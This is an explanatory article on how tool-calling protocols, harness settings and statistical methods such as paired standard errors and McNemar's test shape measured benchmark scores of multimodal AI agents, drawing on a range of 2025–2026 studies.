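# How tool-call protocols change the measured performance of multimodal AI agents

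## The three protocols and what differs between them

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and writes text in reply. Software cuts a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, much as it does with words, so the model's context can hold both the picture and the question. The context is everything the model can draw on when it produces the next word. Developers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the percentage each model gets right.

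Since 2025 many of these models have also worked as agents, which means they can call other programs before answering, for instance to enlarge a corner of the picture or do a calculation. The same model often gets a different score on the same questions when it can use tools. Sometimes the tools cause the difference, but switching them on usually also changes other things that can affect the score, such as the instructions, the length limits and the way a scorer finds the answer.

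A protocol is the full set of rules under which a model takes a test: the prompt, the tools, what the tools return, the limits, and the scoring of missing answers. In the base protocol, the model gets the image and the question and must answer without tools. In the code protocol, it writes programs and receives their output as text, images, or both. In the interleaved protocol, it calls image tools such as crop or zoom while reasoning, and receives the new images in its context before it continues.

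### The agent loop

These models act by writing text, so a tool call is a short passage in an agreed format that names an operation and its inputs. A separate program, the harness, scans what the model writes. When a call appears, the harness pauses the model, runs the operation and adds the result, called the observation, to the context. The model then continues, and either writes another call or gives its answer. A round is one model turn that contains one or more calls, plus the observations that come back. Most harnesses set a round limit, which is the maximum number of rounds.

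*PyVision* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a plain version of the loop, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the question, gives the photograph's size in pixels and the name of the variable it is already loaded into. It also instructs the model to put Python code between one pair of markers and the final answer between another. Printed output comes back to the model as text, and plots come back as images. Each piece of code runs in its own process, so a crash does not end the run. Variables carry over from one round to the next.

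In one example, GPT-4.1 has to identify the type of shop that a tiny advertising board in an outdoor scene belongs to. The model estimates the board's coordinates and crops the image there, but the crop contains a piece of walkway instead. Its second crop, higher up and further right, contains a trellis and some plants. The third crop contains the board, which advertises yoga, and the model answers that the shop is a yoga studio.

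OpenAI popularised the phrase "thinking with images" for this way of working with its o3 model, announced on 16 April 2025. *TIR-Bench* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes o3 as writing code that crops, flips or rotates the picture, running the code, and reasoning from the altered version. ViperGPT was already answering questions about pictures by writing Python in 2023, but Zhao and colleagues class it as a single-turn system, which cannot look at a result and try again. A series of open models with similar abilities followed o3. Many of them have 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards.

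### One question, three ways

Suppose an agent is given a 4,000-pixel-wide photograph of a bay and asked which of four colours a distant kayak is. The kayak is 40 pixels wide.

Under the base protocol, the harness often shrinks the photograph before the model sees it. *VisSearch-Bench* (2026), a test of visual search, limits the longest side of an image to 1,536 pixels, which makes the kayak about 15 pixels long. The model can reason in text for as long as its limits allow, but it gets only this one view and no further information about the kayak.

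Under the interleaved protocol, the model writes the name of a crop tool and four coordinates. Suppose the harness cuts out a region 300 pixels wide and enlarges it fourfold, the most that the *VisSearch-Bench* settings permit. If the crop comes from the original file, the kayak is now 160 pixels long. Enlargement adds no detail, but the crop keeps the kayak's original 40 pixels, compared with 15 in the base run. If the crop comes from the shrunken copy, it holds only the same 15 pixels, enlarged. Both designs can be called "a zoom tool", but only cropping from the original file gives the model new detail.

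Under the code protocol, the model writes a few lines of Python. The code may display the same crop, in which case the run looks much like the interleaved one. Or it may compute the average colour inside a small box and print the red, green and blue values, say 226, 98 and 31, from which the model concludes that the kayak is orange without looking at it again. If the box is on the water by mistake, the code prints the water's colour, and the model receives no image that would reveal the error.

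### How the call is written, and what comes back

The kayak example shows a problem with the names, which describe separate choices that systems combine freely. "Code" describes how the model writes its request, and "interleaved" describes what the tool returns and where that output goes.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a paper on an environment for testing visual agents, groups earlier benchmarks by how the agent acts: through structured tool calls, executable code, or a graphical interface plus tools. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction among six open models in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. Five of them (DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, all from 2025) request a crop by filling in a fixed tool schema, the text in the prompt that describes the available tools and how to call them. The sixth, Thyme, crops images with Python code, which can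 also return a cropped image.

*Thyme* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, August 2025) first reasons about the question, then decides whether to write code. The code can crop, zoom, rotate, raise the contrast, calculate, or combine several of these operations, and the model chooses every parameter. A sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, executes the code and returns the result for the next round. *DeepEyesV2* (Hong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds web search. Its sandbox can return altered images, measurements, arrays, plots or execution logs. A text search returns the titles and snippets of five pages, and an image search returns five visually similar pages, each with a thumbnail. All of these results are added to the context as observations. *S1-VL* (2026) uses a similar setup for scientific images, with one Python session that stays open for the whole question.

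*AIR* (Han, Lan and colleagues, 2026) is designed for heavy calculation. The sandbox must always return text, and the model continues from its earlier reasoning, its code and that text. Although the method's full name includes "adaptive interleaved reasoning", it alternates between prose and code. The image enters the context once, at the start, so by the definitions above AIR follows the code protocol with text observations.

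Other papers use "interleaved" differently. In *ThinkMorph-SSL* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), interleaved reasoning means that the model generates pictures between passages of text, without an external tool. This may help with a geometry problem that needs an auxiliary line, or with imagining a room from another angle. It is much less promising for the kayak, because a redrawn kayak contains only what the model had already picked up from the photograph, and Zhang and colleagues note that generated images often lose fine detail from the original. *AgentVista* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses "interleaved tool use" for tasks that need calls from at least two categories of tool, such as web search and image processing.

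Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *VTC-Bench*, ran 19 models under settings labelled "Base", "Code" and "Inter.", an easily misread abbreviation of "interface". In the interface setting, the model can call 32 ready-made operations from OpenCV, a standard image-processing library. In the code setting, it has to write raw OpenCV code, and the prompt restricts it to a listed set of operations. Their code and interface scores therefore mostly compare two ways of writing a call, and give little information about whether images or text came back.

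| How the call is written | What comes back | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed schema | An image | DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Mini-o3, Qwen3-VL with a crop tool |
| Fixed schema | An image, detected features or a status message, depending on the tool | The 32-tool interface of Zhu and colleagues |
| Free code | Text only | AIR |
| Free code | Text, images or both | Thyme, DeepEyesV2, PyVision |
| No call | An image that the model itself generates | ThinkMorph-SSL |

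### The benchmarks that recur

Much of the evidence comes from eight tests. In the first four, the answer to most questions is in a small part of a large image. The other four cover charts and mathematics, where calculation may matter more than a closer look at the image. The question counts come from Wang and colleagues.

- V*: 191 multiple-choice questions about the attributes and relative positions of small objects in large photographs.
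- HR-Bench: multiple-choice questions about fine detail in very large images, with 800 items at 4K resolution and 800 at 8K.
- VisualProbe: 515 visual-search questions with free-form answers, in easy, medium and hard sets.
- MME-RealWorld-Lite: 1,919 multiple-choice questions about high-resolution scenes from everyday and professional settings.
- ChartQA: questions about charts that require reading values and reasoning with them.
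- CharXiv: descriptive and reasoning questions about charts from scientific papers.
- MathVista: a broad collection of mathematical problems that depend on a figure, plot or photograph.
- MathVerse: mathematical problems with diagrams, each in several versions that move information between the text and the diagram.

V* is the usual first choice for testing a zoom tool, but it is so small that one question changes the score by about half a percentage point. Li and colleagues also judged its problems often too simple for 2025 models, which is part of why they and others built harder test sets designed around tool use.

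### What changes along with the tools

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, start from the idea that tools change several steps between the question and the scored answer at once. They worked with text-only questions, but the idea applies equally to images. They separate how the scorer reads the answer, the reasoning before the answer, the decision to call a tool, and the information the tool returns; images and longer runs add to this list.

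The first difference is the system prompt. Wang and colleagues kept the model's weights and sampling settings the same in both runs. They used each model's official prompt for the run with tools, including its schema, parser, special markers and return format, and replaced it in the run without tools with two short sentences asking for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. Even this fairly clean comparison therefore changes the whole prompt, including parts that don't describe the tool. The default prompt of Zhu and colleagues goes further by telling the model to describe the image in detail, apply one tool, examine the output and repeat. A detailed description might help the model regardless of what the tool does.

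The call format and the software around it also vary. A call can be a line of ordinary text or a structured turn in the model's native tool-calling format. Zhu and colleagues used the Qwen-Agent framework for models with solid native support and Thyme's framework for the rest. Sandboxes differ in how much they repair faulty code. Thyme's sandbox stops any program after 10 seconds, but it also corrects indentation, moves crop boxes back inside the image and supplies common imports. Zhang and colleagues added these repairs because models of about 7 billion parameters often make small coding errors, which could cause the same code to fail in a stricter sandbox.

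The protocols also differ in the answer parser, the program that finds the final answer in the model's output. Wang and colleagues' parser looks for a tagged answer, then for a boxed one, and passes anything that does not match exactly to a second language model to judge. Su and colleagues use GPT-4.1 as the judge throughout. A parser that suits one protocol's format better than another's will produce a gap in scores even if the tools have no effect.

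Input resolution matters for the reason shown in the kayak example. A run with tools can give the model more images and more total pixels. The *VisSearch-Bench* settings, for example, allow up to 20 images per task, including the initial, retrieved and cropped ones. The prompt may also state the image's dimensions, as in Zhu and colleagues' tests, which helps the model choose coordinates.

Token allowances limit how much a model may write. A token is a word or part of one. Zhu and colleagues set limits of 16,384 tokens for standard open models, 40,960 for open models trained to reason at length, and 65,536 for proprietary models. In a run with many rounds, a cap on each turn allows much more writing than the same cap on the whole run. Returned images also take up context.

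Round limits are hard to compare because researchers count different things:

- Wang and colleagues allow 12 tool calls.
- Zhu and colleagues allow 20 rounds in Qwen-Agent.
- Su and colleagues allow 30 turns.
- The *VisSearch-Bench* settings allow 30 rounds and 60 calls, with at most four calls in a round, and leave the final submission out of the count.
- *InterLV-Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search across text and images, has limits of 3, 7 and 10 interactions for its three levels of difficulty.

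A limit of two rounds would have stopped GPT-4.1 before it found the yoga sign.

Studies differ in how they treat runs that end without an answer. In the experiments where Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupt the returned images, they count a run that passes the limit without an answer as wrong. In a follow-up, they tell the model that no more tools are available and make it answer at once, which is called a forced answer. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski add an answer line when the budget runs out and read whatever the model writes there. The base protocol has a milder version of the problem, since a long chain of reasoning can also hit its token cap. Gu and colleagues found many such unfinished outputs when they gave a model more room to reason in text about difficult spatial questions, and they scored them as wrong.

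A model can also have access to a tool and rarely use it. In Wang and colleagues' runs on V*, Thyme averaged 0.1 tool calls per question, while Mini-o3 averaged 2.1. So for most questions in its "tool" run, Thyme answered directly, but under a different prompt from the one used in the direct-answer run.

The connection to the model can also differ. Li and colleagues ran o3 through Microsoft's Azure service when it had no code interpreter and through OpenAI's own service when it had one. The change of service may well have had no effect, but the published comparison cannot rule one out. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), a set of 1,116 scientific questions with images, distinguishes the standard tool-free baseline behind its leaderboard from a tool-free control that uses the same interface as the tool run.

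## How to measure the difference between two protocols

The usual way to compare two protocols is to run one model on the same questions under both and subtract one score from the other. For a run with tools and a run without them, the result is the tool gap:

tool gap = accuracy with tools − accuracy without tools

Suppose a model answers 150 of 200 test questions correctly without tools (75%) and 156 with them (78%), so its tool gap is +3 points. The tools could produce this gap by correcting six wrong answers and changing no other results, by correcting 15 and making 9 right answers wrong, or by correcting 40 and making 34 wrong. In the last case, turning on the tools changes the result on more than a third of the questions, and nearly half of those changes are for the worse.

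The cause is simple arithmetic. Questions that the model gets right both times count equally in both scores, so they cancel, and questions it gets wrong both times count in neither. What remains is

tool gap = (fixed − broken) / number of questions

where a fixed question goes from wrong to right when tools become available, and a broken one goes from right to wrong. Two published percentages give only the difference between these counts. Finding the counts themselves takes the results for each question.

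### Four kinds of changed answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, also check whether the model called the tool on each changed question. They used a crop-and-zoom tool and two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, but their method needs only paired runs and a record of the tool calls.

Let F be the group of questions that the model fails without tools, and S the group that it gets right. Accuracy without tools is just the share of questions in S, written P(S). Accuracy with tools has a part from each group:

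accuracy with tools = P(F) × P(right | F) + P(S) × P(right | S)

Here P(right | F) means the share of group F that the model gets right once it has tools. Subtracting P(S) gives the tool gap. Since P(right | S) − 1 is the same as −P(wrong | S), the result simplifies to

tool gap = P(F) × P(right | F) − P(S) × P(wrong | S)

which is fixed minus broken again. Each part then divides into questions with a tool call and questions without one, which makes four terms. In the version of the example with 15 fixed and 9 broken, suppose they come out as follows:

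- Call gain, failures fixed after a call: 12 questions, or 6.0 points.
- No-call gain, failures fixed without a call: 3 questions, or 1.5 points.
- Call harm, successes broken after a call: 6 questions, or 3.0 points.
- No-call harm, successes broken without a call: 3 questions, or 1.5 points.

The gap is 6.0 + 1.5 − 3.0 − 1.5 = 3.0 points.

Ma and colleagues call the no-call terms "schema gain" and "schema harm", because the tool schema is in the prompt even when the model doesn't call the tool. They caution that these terms don't isolate the schema's effect, because other parts of the prompt may have changed too and some answers change between any two runs.

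The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any pair of runs, whatever caused the changes. A fix that follows a tool call may not have been caused by it. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has to name the material of a glove. The agent writes code that only displays the original photograph again, then answers. A text-only model gets the same question right at the first attempt. The harm terms are ambiguous in a similar way. If a run reaches its round limit without an answer and the scorer marks it wrong, the question counts as call harm even though no tool output misled the model.

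### Group size, calling rate and success rate

Ma and colleagues then write each term as a product of three factors, which they call mass, policy and quality. For call gain:

call gain = P(F) × P(call | F) × P(right | call, F)

The factors are the size of the group, how often the model calls the tool on that group, and how often those calls end in the outcome being counted. In the example, suppose the model called the tool on 30 of its 50 failures and 60 of its 150 successes.

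| Result without tools | Tool called? | Questions | Changed | Rate of change | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Yes | 30 | 12 fixed | 40% | +6.0 |
| Wrong | No | 20 | 3 fixed | 15% | +1.5 |
| Right | Yes | 60 | 6 broken | 10% | −3.0 |
| Right | No | 90 | 3 broken | 3.3% | −1.5 |

Call gain is 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.06, or 6 points. An agent that called the tool on all 50 failures and fixed the same 12 would have the same call gain but a success rate of 24%. That agent probably needs better crops, whereas the one in the table might improve by calling more often on hard questions.

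The group sizes can determine whether the tool gap is positive or negative. A model that already gets 90% right has at most 10 points to gain and 90 to lose. Suppose it has 180 successes and 20 failures and calls the tool every time. If the calls fix 40% of the failures and break 5% of the successes, it gains 8 questions and loses 9. The gap is negative even though the tool is eight times as likely to fix a failure as to break a success. So a comparison of tool gaps between a weak model and a strong one is partly a comparison of their base scores. The base score also changes as a single model improves, which is why Ma and colleagues needed the factors to interpret their training runs, where harm fell but the correction of hard failures barely improved.

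However, the 25-point difference between 40% and 15% does not measure the causal effect of calling the tool. The model chooses when to call, so the 30 failures where it made a call may differ from the other 20 in ways unrelated to the tool.

Figures that might explain an overall score can be much less precise than the score itself, because they rest on smaller groups. Ma and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and recalculates every figure. Before they trained Qwen2.5-VL, its accuracy with tools was 41.9% (95% interval 39.8% to 44.1%). Of the questions it failed without tools and called a tool for, it answered 9.7% correctly with tools (95% interval 2.6% to 16.8%).

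### Solved-set overlap

A model's solved set under a protocol is the set of questions it answers correctly. Guo and colleagues measure how much of the solved set with tools is also reachable without them:

overlap = questions solved both with and without tools / questions solved with tools

In the example, the model solves 156 questions with tools and 141 of those without them, so the overlap is 90%. The other 15 questions form the tool-only solved set.

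A high overlap between the questions a model gets right with and without tools is weak evidence that the tools add little, because the two scores limit how low the overlap can be. If a model gets 150 of 200 questions right without tools and 156 with them, the two sets must share between 106 and 150 questions, which is 68% to 96% of the 156. An overlap of 141 questions (90%) leaves 15 that the model got right only with tools, or 30% of the 50 it failed without them. This share of failures is probably the better measure of whether tools extend what a model can do, although neither percentage includes the nine questions the model got right only without tools.

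The result also depends on the choice of reference. Guo and colleagues use two references, the same agent with tools forbidden and a separately trained model that reasons only in text. They count a question as tool-only if both references answer it incorrectly, and they found an overlap of 93% for DeepEyesV2 and 96% for Thyme. Adding a reference can shrink the tool-only set but not enlarge it, because a correct answer from any reference removes the question. Figures based on one reference are therefore not comparable with figures based on two.

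Guo and colleagues also use per-question agreement, the share of questions that are either right under both protocols or wrong under both. In the example, this is 176 out of 200, or 88%. Unlike overlap, agreement falls both when right answers become wrong and when wrong answers become right.

Another of their measures covers only the questions on which the agent called a tool. Of the 90 such questions in the example, 54 are right both times, 18 are wrong both times, 12 are fixed and 6 are broken. The fixed and broken questions are therefore 13% and 7% of the called questions. The corresponding terms of Ma and colleagues are 6 and 3 points because they are shares of the whole test. The smaller denominator can make the rates too sensitive to individual questions. Thyme called its tool on only 16 chart questions in this analysis, so one question changes its chart rates by more than 6 points.

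### The paired error and McNemar's test

Would the +3 points appear again on another 200 questions of the same kind? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. When two systems answer the same questions, he recommends working from the difference on each one. Here a fixed question scores +1, a broken one −1, and an unchanged one 0. The paired standard error, a measure of how far the observed gap typically falls from the true one, is

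standard error = √(variance of the differences / number of questions)

The mean difference in the example is 0.03. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 24 − 200 × 0.03² = 23.82. Dividing by 199 gives a variance of about 0.12, so the standard error is √(0.12 / 200), or about 2.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about −1.8 to +7.8 points. The result is consistent with the tool lowering the score slightly or raising it by more than seven points.

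When the gap between two protocols is small, its standard error is close to √(fixed + broken) divided by the number of questions, so it depends mostly on how many answers changed. On 200 questions, a 3-point gain has a standard error of 1.2 points if 6 answers were fixed and none broken, and 4.3 points if 40 were fixed and 34 broken.

This calculation requires more than the two scores. With only the scores, one could treat the runs as if they used separate sets of questions, but the resulting error of 4.2 points is larger than necessary because both runs share the same easy and hard questions. Sida Wang (2025) compared many pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on many benchmarks, the paired error is close to the error of a single score, √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. That gives 3.1 points here, which may overstate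 the error because we are comparing one model under two protocols, not two different models.

McNemar's test looks at the changed answers alone. If the two protocols were equally good, each changed answer would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), which uses the test to compare scoring methods, gives the common version with a small correction for whole-number counts:

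statistic = (|fixed − broken| − 1)² / (fixed + broken)

For 15 and 9, the statistic is 25 / 24, or 1.04, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The calculation excludes the 176 unchanged questions because they don't show which protocol is better.

The formula is an approximation that becomes unreliable when few answers change. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities below 25 changed answers, and the example has 24. If the two protocols were equally good, the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 9, in either direction, would be 0.31. With 24 changed answers, the split would have to reach 18 to 6, a gap of 6 points, to be significant.

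The test is too small to detect a modest benefit reliably, so these results don't prove that the tools do nothing. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes a similar case with 500 questions, where one system is truly 2 points better and 10% of the answers differ. McNemar's test detects the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it does, the measured difference is on average 1.9 times the true one, because only samples that overstate the difference reach significance. With 2,000 questions, the chance of detection rises to nearly 80%. Miller's sample-size formula gives about 1,040 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point gap, if about as many answers change as in the invented example.

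A statistically significant result rules out only chance. A protocol artefact, such as a gap caused by a mismatched answer parser, can also have a very low p-value.

### A repeat base run as a yardstick

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

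Suppose that, without tools, the model in the example always gets 130 of the questions right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 40. Its average score is then 150. If it gets exactly 150 right in one run, a second run without tools will on average get 10 of those wrong and 10 others right. So an average of 20 answers change even when the protocol stays the same, compared with the 24 that changed when tools were added.

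If p is the chance of a correct answer on some question, a repeat run fixes it with probability (1 − p) × p and breaks it with probability p × (1 − p). These are equal, so random changes cancel on average in the tool gap, but they inflate the separate counts of fixed and broken answers, which makes both the gains and the harms look larger. They also produce no-call gains and no-call harms even when the tool schema has no effect.

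A repeat base run gives an estimate of how many fixes and breaks occur by chance. Here we would expect about 10 of each, so the tool run's 15 fixes look like a small excess and its 9 breaks look ordinary. The repeat run also gives a baseline for overlap. Two base runs of this model would share about 140 of 150 solved questions, or 93%, so a tool run with an overlap of 90% is hardly different.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces randomness but does not reliably remove it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times in each of twelve set-ups on the same 500 software tasks. The gap between the highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the set-up. At temperature zero, one agent's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%, because rounding and the way servers batch requests can change an early word, and the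 runs then diverge. These were long text-based tasks, so the spread may differ for questions about images.

There is less evidence on image agents. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and found that scores varied by at most 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues ran Mini-o3 with its crop tool on V* under four random seeds and got an average of 85.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. In their main comparison, the same set-up scored 87.8%, against 82.3% without tools. Using the four-run average would cut that gap from 5.5 points to 2.8, though the score without tools could also have been high or low by chance. Noise also differs between the models in their comparison because they kept each developer's official settings, with DeepEyes at temperature zero and Mini-o3 at 1.0.

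The standard remedy is to run both protocols several times. Miller advises averaging the results for each question first, then computing the paired error across those averages. Treating ten runs of 200 questions as 2,000 independent questions makes the error far too small. The simple form of McNemar's test no longer applies, because it requires each result to be either right or wrong, and an average can fall in between.

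Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. For the coding agents, detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36, according to the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, as summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026).

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make runs more repeatable, even though it looks like an easier fix. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, temperature zero can make it always get the first right and the second wrong. This increases the differences between questions, and the measurement then describes the model at a setting that people may not use.

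Sida Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from variation in the model's answers, from data noise, which comes from using one particular set of questions. He finds that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging over repeat runs helps a lot. But repeat runs on V* can't show how a model would do on a different set of photographs.

### What a half-point difference on V* means

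V* has 191 questions, so each is worth 0.52 percentage points. In the runs by Guo and colleagues, Thyme scored 82.7% (158 correct) with its code tool and 83.8% (160 correct) with tools forbidden. DeepEyesV2 scored 82.2% (157 correct) with tools and 80.6% (154 correct) without. Differences of two and three questions are weak evidence that tools hurt Thyme and help DeepEyesV2.

A published V* difference of 0.5 or 1 point is best read as no detectable difference, because a difference that small cannot be significant at the 5% level in a single pair of runs. Even if every changed answer goes in the same direction, the exact McNemar test needs at least six changes to reach significance, since five would all go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. Six questions on V* are 3.1 points. When some answers change in each direction, as they usually do, the difference must be larger still.

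The V* sub-scores are even coarser. One question is worth 0.9 points on the attribute sub-score, which has 115 questions, and 1.3 points on the spatial-relation sub-score, which has 76.

Running each protocol more times would make smaller differences detectable. Miller considers a hypothetical comparison of two systems on 198 questions, about the size of V*. The smallest true difference that it would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each system, and 7.5 points with ten. He assumes that difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which overstates the noise for models that already score above 80%. If about as many answers changed as in the invented example, the smallest difference detectable at the same rate with one run of each protocol on V* would be about 7 points.

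A larger benchmark is the other option, but its item count can overstate the evidence. According to *Learning Where to Look* (2026), the 800 items in each half of HR-Bench are 200 questions, each repeated with the answer options in four different orders. Each half therefore has about as many distinct questions as V*. A model that sees the relevant detail will tend to get all four versions right, so the four results are not independent. Miller's solution is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations within each group of related items before squaring them. If a model always got all four versions right or all four wrong, the true standard error would be twice the one calculated by treating the items as independent.

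Comparing many systems also raises the risk that some differences will look significant by chance. Wang and colleagues report tool gaps for six models on five benchmarks, which makes 30 comparisons. If tools had no effect anywhere, we would still expect one or two of them to pass a 5% test. The same risk applies on a smaller scale to the base, code and interleaved protocols, which form three pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) fits a single statistical model to all the systems, with the difficulty of each question as a shared component, and corrects for the number of comparisons. For two systems, this method gives the same paired and clustered errors as Miller's.

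## What tool instructions and call formats do on their own

Several experiments measure how much the prompt and the call format alone change the score. Some withhold the tool's output, while others keep the same tools and vary how the model calls them.

### Describing a tool and then blocking it

Ma and colleagues added a third condition to their usual pair of runs. In this condition, the prompt described the crop-and-zoom tool, but the harness did not execute it. The scores below are averages over V*, both halves of HR-Bench and the three VisualProbe sets, measured before either model received further training.

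| Model | No tool | Tool described but blocked | Tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4 | 42.6 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 40.0 | 61.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL scored an average of 6.2 points lower with the cropping tool than without it, but it lost 5.8 of those points even when the tool was blocked and it received no crops. An ordinary paired comparison would miss this and suggest that cropping hurts the model. Results varied by benchmark. On HR-Bench 4K, the model scored 69.2% without tools, 66.9% with the tool blocked, and 70.6% with it working. On the easy VisualProbe set, it scored 39.0% without tools, 24.8% with the tool blocked, and 21.3% with it working.

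Qwen3-VL's scores fell much further when the tool was blocked. The largest drop was on V*, from 82.7% to 57.1%, a net loss of 49 correct answers out of 191 questions. With the tool working, the model scored 90.1% on V*.

The drop can't be attributed entirely to the description. Qwen3-VL's developers had trained it to use this tool, so it is likely to respond to a question about a tiny object by requesting a crop. If no crop arrives, the run may end with a request instead of an answer, or the model may guess at a detail it would normally have enlarged. The blocked score would then also reflect the interruption. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no such training, lost less than half as much.

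Qwen3-VL's answers to questions on which it did not call the working tool also suggest that blocking was a cause. If the tool description were a serious distraction, many of these answers should have changed too, but the no-call gain and no-call harm were each only about 1 point. This evidence is suggestive at best, because both figures are shares of the whole test and would also be small if the model called the tool on most questions. The questions it answered without a call may also have been the easy ones.

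Ma and colleagues call blocking an artificial constraint and reject the blocked run as a baseline. Qwen3-VL's gain from the tool would be 21.2 points instead of 8.2 if measured from that run, but the extra 13 points would come from lifting the block. Counting the runs that ended in an unanswered call would help separate the two causes, as would testing a prompt that describes the tool but says it is out of service.

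### One model with two baselines

Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B without further training, both answering directly and inside an agent loop with working tools. The model scored lower in the loop on all eleven benchmarks, by 11.7 points on average. Its score fell from 80.63% to 62.83% on V* and from 86.36% to 47.60% on ChartQA, but by less than a point on a test of counting objects in photographs.

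Because the tools worked, this drop reflects faulty code and unhelpful crops as well as the prompt and call format. A side experiment in the paper suggests that the format accounts for much of the drop on some tests. The researchers trained a copy of the model on 9,500 agent-style examples after deleting the reasoning and replacing the code with a Python command that does nothing. The examples kept their multi-round structure but contained nothing about where to look. In the agent loop, with a fixed line of text in place of any returned image, this copy scored 79.06% on V* and 72.62% on HR-Bench 4K, close to the original model's direct scores of 80.63% and 71.25%. Shao and colleagues conclude that the copy had gone back to answering directly inside the agent format. It did not recover on every test, scoring 63.21% on spatial relations in flat images, below the original model's 70.51% in the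 loop.

Scores depend on the harness as well as the model. When Ma and colleagues gave the same untrained model a crop tool with a fixed schema, its V* score fell by about 3 points, from 78.0% to 74.9%. In the code-based loop used by Shao and colleagues, it fell by nearly 18 points. The two set-ups differ in too many ways to identify the cause, but neither figure can be treated as the general effect of putting this model in an agent loop.

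These low agent scores matter when they serve as the baseline for a trained model. Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL on 65,000 examples of multi-round tool use in which the tools returned real images, and tested the trained model in the agent loop.

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct | Untrained, agent loop | Trained, agent loop | Change from agent baseline | Change from direct baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
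| V* | 80.63 | 62.83 | 78.53 | +15.7 | −2.1 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.25 | 54.75 | 69.25 | +14.5 | −2.0 |
| ChartQA | 86.36 | 47.60 | 64.48 | +16.9 | −21.9 |
| CharXiv | 22.00 | 20.30 | 39.80 | +19.5 | +17.8 |

The trained model beats the agent baseline (the untrained model in the agent loop) on ten of the eleven benchmarks, but it beats the direct baseline (the untrained model answering directly) on only one, CharXiv. On V*, it answers 30 more questions correctly than the agent baseline and 4 fewer than the direct baseline. A difference of 4 questions is too small to detect on this test, so whether the result is a large improvement or no visible change depends on the baseline.

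The comparison with the agent baseline shows that training clearly improved the model's performance inside this harness. Someone deciding whether to switch from the original model needs the comparison with the direct baseline, which gives little reason to switch for V* and a strong reason not to for ChartQA. Neither difference is a tool gap as defined earlier, because measuring that gap would require running the trained model without tools.

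### The "tool-use tax"

The comparisons so far measure the combined effect of several changes. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, separate these effects by adding two intermediate conditions. (This is a different group from the developers of Thyme.) Their tests are text-only. One uses GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, with a calculator. The other uses HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, with tools for searching and reading sentences. Most versions of the questions contain distractors, added text that is on topic but does not help.

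The four conditions are:

1. The model reasons step by step in ordinary text.
2. The prompt switches to the function-calling style, but there are no tools.
3. The model can call tools, but each call returns a stub with no useful content.
4. The tools work.

Each step changes the score by some amount, and the three changes add up to the full difference between conditions 1 and 4:

total gap = style effect + protocol effect + execution effect

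| Test | Model | Style | Protocol | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | −33.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-32B | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | −15.6 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4.1-mini | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | −14.1 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | −2.5 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | −1.1 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 |

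Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the calling procedure the "tool-use tax". On GSM8K, this loss is larger than the gain from the working calculator for all three models.

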